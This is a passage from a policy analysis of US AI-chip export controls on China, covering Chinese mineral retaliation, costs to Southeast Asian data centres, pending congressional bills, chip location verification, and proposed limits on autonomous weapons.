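
Controls meant to slow China's AI weapons could end up slowing American ones if China responds by restricting exports of the metals they need. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and most of its germanium, and refines about 90 per cent of its rare earths, a group of 17 metals that includes the ones in the strongest permanent magnets. Modern military radars use gallium in the chips that send and receive their signals, and thermal cameras have germanium lenses. Rare-earth magnets go into the motors that move a missile's fins and turn a drone's propellers.

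| Date | American or allied step | Chinese step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands bring in controls on chipmaking machines | Export licences for gallium and germanium | Exports fell and prices outside China rose |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and more machines | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China suspended the ban in November 2025 for about a year |
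| April 2025 | President Trump sharply raises tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Some carmakers stopped production lines |
| October 2025 | BIS has just extended its restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries | Much wider rare-earth controls, including on some goods made abroad | Both governments suspended their new rules in November 2025 |

In December 2024 China also restricted exports of critical minerals to all American military users (The Asia Group, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). The November 2025 suspension did not cover this restriction, so American arms makers got less relief than civilian companies.

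The damage to weapons production is hard to measure. One American maker of drone parts reportedly delayed military orders by up to two months in 2025 while it looked for magnets from outside China. But a radar needs very little gallium, and traders can send small amounts through third countries, much as smugglers do with chips. Arms makers can also outbid civilian buyers in a shortage, as the PLA can for accelerators. The heat-resistant samarium magnets in missiles and fighter aircraft are harder to get because almost no one outside China makes samarium metal. Building other sources takes years and costs taxpayers money. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in the American rare-earth miner MP Materials.

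The effect on American policy is much clearer. In July 2025 Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. That month it also decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In the autumn, Washington suspended the affiliates rule in return for China suspending its new rare-earth controls.

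The chip controls did not cause all of this. China introduced rare-earth licences in April 2025 in response to tariffs, and it might have used its position in minerals sooner or later anyway. The threat has not stopped every new control either, since BIS issued the remote-access rule during the truce. But before each new rule, Washington now has to consider whether China will respond by cutting off magnets.

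### Costs to other countries

The remote-access rule came as a shock to Malaysia, which attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). Investors and lenders are now reconsidering the risks. Shares in MN Holdings, a company in the sector, fell by as much as 19 per cent during trading on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*).

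The governments of Malaysia and Singapore have responded quite mildly. Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted business centre and said it did not condone companies using their links with it to break other countries' laws. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that it is also discussing the details with American officials. Neither country has much to gain from a public quarrel, because their data centres need American chips. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) warn of damage to the region's reputation and AI plans, though the article also identifies a chance to improve oversight.

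Much of Southeast Asia's appeal to investors was that it could serve both American and Chinese companies. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes technology companies from both countries competing there for land and electricity. The loss of Chinese tenants follows directly from the rule's aim. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers could reasonably see the exemption for its American competitors as protectionist, whatever BIS intended.

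Licensing also requires companies to reveal a great deal about their business. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai objects that BIS's approach would make applicants disclose a data centre's purpose, its business model, who rents its computing power and even the design of the models. The Fudan centre fairly describes this as a largely one-way demand for transparency, but BIS could hardly enforce a limit on renting to Chinese companies without knowing who the tenants are.

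In the longer term, the United States risks losing foreign buyers to suppliers that attach fewer conditions to their products. The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited how many chips 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, could buy, according to ITIF. Washington never enforced it, but a company planning a data centre to last 15 years may still take it into account. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that such worries may help explain why affected American suppliers did not find new customers in allied countries. Buyers have few good alternatives to Nvidia at present, so they would probably switch only once Huawei or another company could offer them enough competitive chips.

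Allied companies can gain when the United States acts alone. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of listed Chinese companies, particularly those in allied countries, earned more revenue after a listing. American companies then lose business while China still gets the technology, which gives Washington a good reason to press its allies for matching controls. But if the allies agree, their companies bear the cost too. The Dutch objections to the MATCH Act are partly about who should pay for a policy whose military benefits go mainly to the United States. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix now depend on annual licences for chipmaking tools instead of a standing permission, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, so they cannot be sure of equipping their Chinese factories from one year to the next.

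### Could the controls make conflict more likely?

A country that expects to fall further behind may decide to fight sooner. Critics of the controls sometimes compare them with the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan's leaders chose to attack Pearl Harbor and seize oil in Southeast Asia before their reserves ran out. China's position is much less desperate than Japan's was. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its navy could not sail without oil. China makes the chips for most of its weapons and can expect to make better chips every year, so it has more reason to wait.

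The controls give China less to lose from a war over Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would have ended that supply, but the controls have already taken away many of those chips. Chinese companies still buy large numbers of other chips from Taiwan, though, and losing either kind would be minor compared with a war against the United States. Capturing the factories would not help China much, because they need foreign parts, software and engineers to keep running. The controls could also make war less likely if they leave the PLA with worse command systems, because its generals may then be less confident of winning.

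Nobody knows whether the controls make a war over Taiwan more or less likely on balance, but even a tiny change in its probability could outweigh all the commercial costs. Suppose the war would cost the world $10 trillion. If the controls raised its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be $10 billion, more than twice Nvidia's H20 write-off. An equal reduction in the probability would have an equally large benefit.

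The controls could also make agreements on military AI harder to reach. If China believes the United States is using them to secure a permanent lead, it has little reason to accept limits that might lock in that lead. The distrust may also spread to technical talks unrelated to chips. But the controls have not prevented all agreement. In November 2024, two years after they began, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments have since discussed human control of other weapons.

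Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on weapons. So far it has relaxed them mainly in return for minerals and trade. That makes them less useful in arms talks, because Beijing has learned that it can get concessions on chips without giving up any weapons.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the idea of an AI race leads governments to drop safety rules and reduces international coordination to weak statements of principle. Because he is criticizing deregulation, and export controls are a form of regulation, his argument applies to them only indirectly. But American officials defend both policies as ways to stay ahead of China, and each new control may strengthen the belief that safety has to wait. Supporters of the controls can reply that a longer lead gives American companies more time to test their models, but competition among those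 companies discourages them from using the time that way.

### Comparing the costs with a delay

One way to compare money with time is to ask how much a month of delay would have to be worth:

break-even value of a month = total cost ÷ months of delay

By the rough estimate given earlier, withholding three million H200s would keep Chinese models about four months further behind. At $30,000 each, the chips would have brought in $90 billion, but Nvidia's actual loss depends on how much of the same production capacity it could use for other customers.

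| Share of the revenue recovered from other buyers | Sales lost | Cost per month of delay in civilian models |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Half | $45 billion | about $11 billion |
| Nine-tenths | $9 billion | about $2 billion |

A month of delay costs more for weapons, because only part of the delay carries over to military systems. If a decision-support system arrived one month late instead of four, each month would cost between $9 billion and $90 billion. A small attack drone would hardly arrive late, so delaying drones could not justify the cost at any plausible price. But attributing the whole cost to weapons would be unfair, because the controls are also meant to limit surveillance and preserve the American lead in AI.

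The table also overstates Nvidia's loss because it counts sales without subtracting what the chips would have cost to make. It leaves out the mineral controls, the costs to other countries and any change in the risk of war.

The value of a month of delay also varies. It might matter enormously just before a war and very little during a long peace. It is worth more if the American military uses the time to prepare, as Bresnick recommends, than if it fields its own systems on the old schedule.

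Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to get. BIS knows which licences it has refused, and companies know which refused orders they replaced with other sales. CSIS recommends that governments regularly analyse the economic effects of their export controls, which would at least improve estimates of the costs. The benefits are harder to estimate because the PLA does not announce when most of its AI systems enter service, and even its own planners may not know how much sooner more chips would have let them field those systems.

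## Which controls could be tightened, and what would that achieve?

Three bills before Congress would tighten the controls on China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit chip sales, the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up, and the MATCH Act would extend the controls on chipmaking machines. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defence bill that contain identical versions of all three, according to Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*. Congress could vote the same week, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes it as on track to pass them.

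| Proposal | Status on 9 December 2026 | Gap it addresses | Weapons it could slow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | In both drafts of the defence bill | Officials' freedom to license chip sales | Decision support, cyberattack, simulation | Largely repeats present practice |
| Chip Security Act | In both drafts | Smuggling | The same | Location does not reveal the user |
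| MATCH Act | In both drafts | Tools and servicing that allies still allow | The same, mostly in the 2030s | Needs allied help; expires after five years |
| More money for BIS | $450 million requested for 2027 | Slow investigations, few inspections | All, to some extent | Little power abroad |
| Duties on distributors | Proposals and company rules | Unknown resellers | All, to some extent | Small orders look ordinary |
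| Control of edge modules | Not a target of the three bills | Parts for drones and missiles | Attack drones, missiles | Very large civilian market |

The annual defence bill is a good place to put tighter chip controls because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Last year Nvidia and the White House persuaded lawmakers to strip a milder chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the final text. The hearings on Jensen Huang and Megaspeed have since made such lobbying much harder.

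### Giving Congress a say over chip sales

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Senator Jim Banks introduced it in April, would require officials to refuse any sale to China of a chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, which includes the B200 and Nvidia's other top-tier Blackwell chips. Officials could still license weaker accelerators such as the H200, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The same rules would apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

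The December text of the defense bill would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed for *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. BIS has required them since November, but a later administration could not drop the requirement if Congress wrote it into law.

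The ban would have little immediate effect, because officials already refuse licences for chips like the B200 by default. It would mainly protect against a change of policy. The earlier formula for the lag between Chinese and American models gives a rough estimate of the value of that protection. The table assumes that China would otherwise have 3 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips sold to China | H100-equivalents | Reduction in China's lag |
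|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H200s, roughly what has arrived under licence | 40,000 | 2 to 3 days |
| 900,000 H200s | 900,000 | about 7 weeks |
| 1 million B200s | 2.3 million | 3 to 4 months |

The middle row is roughly what the January licensing rule could allow, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). All three rows concern civilian models, so the delay to weapons would be shorter.

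Congress would struggle to block H200 sales with its power to object. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution within the 30 days, and if the president vetoed it, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Khawam explains that the procedure comes from the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions without ever blocking a sale. Private objections from committees have worked better, because the State Department usually holds back an arms sale while a senior committee member objects, and the same practice could develop for chips.

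A less noticed part of the April version might do more. It would require officials to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and to explain how they had accounted for military-civil fusion. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the most likely buyers, as a Chinese military company. An official who took the certificate seriously could hardly sign it for Tencent, and perhaps not for any large Chinese cloud company.

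The April version is also meant to stop Nvidia from designing chips to fit just under the limits. Officials would have to refuse export licences for chips first sold after 1 January 2026 if they had a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a lower TPP with a high enough performance density. But memory speed is used only to decide which chips require notice to Congress. A new chip with the same figures as the H20, which has slow processing and very fast memory, would therefore not be banned outright. Such a chip would suit an army that wants to run a model someone else has trained.

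### How location checks work

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that leave the country legally and are then smuggled elsewhere. It would give the Commerce Department a year to start demanding proof that smugglers have not diverted them. Stan mentions audits and location checks as possible proof.

One way to check a chip's location uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system that would work in roughly these steps:

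1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, which the chip uses to sign messages.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the message and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

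Light covers about 200 kilometres a millisecond in ordinary optical fibre and 300 in empty space.

| Round-trip time | Limit for ordinary fibre | Limit at the full speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 8 milliseconds | 800 km | 1,200 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a company registers a chip as being in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it cannot be in China, because even Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. This check does not require trusting the company. A replica with a copied serial number, like those in the Super Micro case, would fail the check because it has no key to sign its answer with.

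A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but if every answer is slow, someone has to go and check where the chip is. A server in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need answers in about a millisecond to rule China out. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

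Cheats can add delay to hide where a chip is, but this cannot make it appear closer to the landmark. A very fast private line can, if the inspectors' calculation assumes ordinary internet speeds rather than the full speed of light. Taking over a landmark would be more effective, because they could then falsify its timings. Extracting a chip's key would also be more effective, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China.

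The check also works only once a chip is running and connected. It cannot track chips while they are being shipped or stored, and a smuggler can keep a chip disconnected from the landmarks. BIS can treat a missing response as suspicious only if it knows that the chip exists and who should have it, so the system needs a register of owners.

The check also does not show who is using the chip, so a Malaysian data centre that rents all its accelerators to a Chinese company would pass.

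The cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest annual server cost is about the price of 420 H200s at $30,000 each. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one that it will reportedly introduce on Blackwell chips. Nvidia has also said it will require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass*).

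Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling had given China 55 per cent more computing power by the end of 2025. The lag formula implies that preventing all of this smuggling would have kept Chinese models about two and a half months further behind, and preventing half of it would have added a little over a month. Location checks could therefore delay China more than blocking the sale of the 900,000 H200s, and cost American companies much less, though they would not recover the chips already in China.

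### Inspections, returns and documents

Avellar and Grunewald consider only methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. They rate inspections highly, but inspectors have to travel and need the owner's cooperation. Live video is cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it below a visit, even though an inspector can guard against faked footage by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

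Their most unusual idea is the random return request, in which BIS would pick serial numbers from its register and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back. This would be a small nuisance for an honest data centre, which already replaces faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators, engineers replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

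A few requests can uncover a large diversion:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^requests

| Share of chips missing | 10 requests | 60 requests |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 98% | more than 99.9% |
| 5 per cent | 40% | 95% |

This works only if the owner cannot fetch a chip back from China in time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want a short deadline and an established courier, whose records would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

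Checking documents is the least intrusive method and among the weakest. An auditor would take a sample of chips and compare the licence, invoice, carrier's tracking data and warehouse records. This might expose a smuggler who sent 500 chips to a warehouse that recorded 300, but a careful smuggler can forge the warehouse record too.

Before a sale, exporters could use software to search company filings for hidden Chinese owners. This would put more of the screening on distributors, which know their customers better than BIS does. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, so a duty on them would be easy to supervise. But distributors usually sell to resellers, so a useful rule would have to make them collect the final customer's name from those resellers, and again each time the goods are resold.

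BIS would need more staff to follow up on the results of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald do not think the requested $450 million would be enough, and suggest that BIS accredit private auditors. No such scheme exists yet. It would allow more audits than BIS could do alone, but an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would have to repeat some of the audits itself.

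### Wider controls on machines

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, Stan reports, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' tools. The earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories, but negotiators softened the bill before its release, and ASML would instead need an American licence. The December text also exempts foreign-owned factories in China, which should help Samsung and SK Hynix.

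Tighter limits on servicing are the change most likely to have an effect soon, because they would apply to machines that China already has. If a factory's lithography machines ran 90 per cent of the time with the maker's help and 70 per cent without it, losing that help would reduce output by about 22 per cent. The loss would probably shrink after the first year or two as Chinese engineers learned to do more of the repairs.

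Stopping machine sales takes longer to have an effect, so the five-year limit is awkward. The law would lapse around the end of 2031, not long after the date when Epoch AI thinks China might have its own advanced lithography machine. The 150 days also give Chinese factories time to stock up, as they did in the summer of 2023.

For weapons, the main effect would be fewer Chinese accelerators and so worse models for decision support. Drones would hardly notice.

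The allies would bear much of the burden. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, and has told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected to all three bills in July. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the MATCH Act. If he fails, the Dutch government may enforce the control grudgingly, and the United States most needs the cooperation of ASML's engineers.

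### Could governments control edge modules?

The proposals in Congress do not cover the chips that investigators keep finding in Russian weapons. The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act excludes products neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so it would leave out the Jetson regardless of its speed. Location checks would not help much either, because they rely on a chip responding to a server, which a drone does not need to do in flight.

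A government could require a licence for every sale of such modules anywhere in the world, but it would mostly be licensing robots and cameras. Closer checks on suspicious orders have a similar problem. Suppose Nvidia sells 500,000 modules of one type in a year and 10,000 of them go to weapons makers. A check that catches 90 per cent of the bad sales and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones would produce this result:

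| | Modules sold | Modules flagged |
|---|---|---|
| For weapons | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| For honest buyers | 490,000 | 24,500 |

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged modules would be for honest buyers. Real checks would probably catch far fewer than 90 per cent of the bad sales, because a dealer can split an order for 1,000 modules into twenty orders of 50.

Tracing parts recovered from wreckage looks more promising. If distributors had to record the serial number and buyer of each module, and require their resellers to do the same, investigators could trace a recovered part to the last seller that kept honest records. Nvidia could then cut off the buyer named in those records. This would work best against companies that need a steady supply, such as the Chinese maker of the V2U drone's minicomputer.

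Washington could tighten controls on Chinese drone makers by letting the suspension of the affiliates rule end on 10 January. Subsidiaries of listed companies would then need licences for modules that they can now usually buy without them. Suppliers would lose few sales, but China might respond by bringing back its own suspended controls.

These measures would not keep edge modules out of weapons altogether, but they could raise the modules' price, interrupt supplies and push designers towards Chinese chips. A delay of a few months might matter more for Russia than for China, because Russia is at war now.

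### Selling China older chips instead

Huang has long argued for looser controls, and the Trump administration adopted much of his reasoning. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. On this view, Chinese developers who write for Nvidia's software are not finding and reporting the faults in Huawei's. Sales also pay for American research, and the government takes its 25 per cent. If the chips are a generation or two old, the United States keeps its lead. As long as China still buys American chips, Washington can also threaten to stop supplies in a crisis.

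The argument is worth taking seriously, partly because the controls are also a gamble. If China makes good accelerators by the early 2030s anyway, American companies will have lost ten years of sales for a delay that may have been worth little to the Pentagon.

American chip sales to China do little to hold Huawei back in 2026, because Huawei is short of memory, not customers. If a Chinese company buys 10,000 H200s instead of Huawei's Ascend chips, another customer will buy the Ascends. The imports therefore add to China's computing power. If Chinese memory production grows as fast as Epoch AI expects, Huawei might have chips to spare by 2028, and American sales could then take business from it.

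Beijing would also have to cooperate, but it has reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imports. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media in January that even with Nvidia's chips, "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering". The threat to cut off supplies also affects only future chips, software and repairs, while chips already delivered keep working for years.

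McGuire would ban all AI chip sales to China because he thinks a permissive policy cannot be enforceable and still protect American security. He may be right about large sales, but his argument is weaker for a few thousand older chips, whose effect on China's total would be hard to detect.

Governments could also loosen the controls by keeping those on machines, as ITIF prefers, and banning chip sales only to military buyers. This would spare American chip companies and Malaysian data centres most of their losses. Allies would also accept a short list more easily, as CoCom's members found. But a ban on military buyers depends on identifying them. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a buyer's stated purpose with its line of business as one of the least effective checks, and a university with both a management school and a missile laboratory would pass it easily. The PLA could also keep downloading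 models that civilian companies trained on their new chips.

### Limits on the weapons themselves

Chip controls can delay an AI weapon, make it more expensive or make it perform worse. They can't determine how an army uses the weapon once it has it, and they don't limit the weapons of the countries that impose them. Preventing software from picking targets that no person has checked requires a rule that addresses this directly, such as one that requires human approval of each target or forbids autonomous attacks in towns. Such a rule would apply equally to a drone with a $249 module and a drone with a better one.

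The United States and China moved slightly in this direction in November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

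The missing text matters because "involved" doesn't specify how much control a person must have. In the strike on Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian investigators, Russian operators sent the drone to a petrol station and its software picked the object to hit. A person was involved in that attack, but whether a person controlled it depends on whether the rule requires someone to approve the area, the type of target or the particular tank. The public accounts don't make clear which is required, and they include no list of weapons or means of checking.

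It would be difficult to check compliance with a rule against drones attacking without an operator's approval. The same drone can wait for approval or attack without it, and the difference may be one setting in its software, so inspectors would learn little from counting drones as they count missiles. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that tools for tracking exported chips could later help to monitor international agreements on AI. That seems plausible for a limit on training very large models, which takes thousands of accelerators in one place, but not for a rule about what a small drone does in the last kilometre of its flight.

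A written promise could still be useful without inspections. Armies train their officers and write their software to a standard, and if that standard is public, other governments can hold them to it. The promise would need more than two signatories, since Russia is already flying drones with AI modules over Ukraine and was not part of the talks in Shenzhen.
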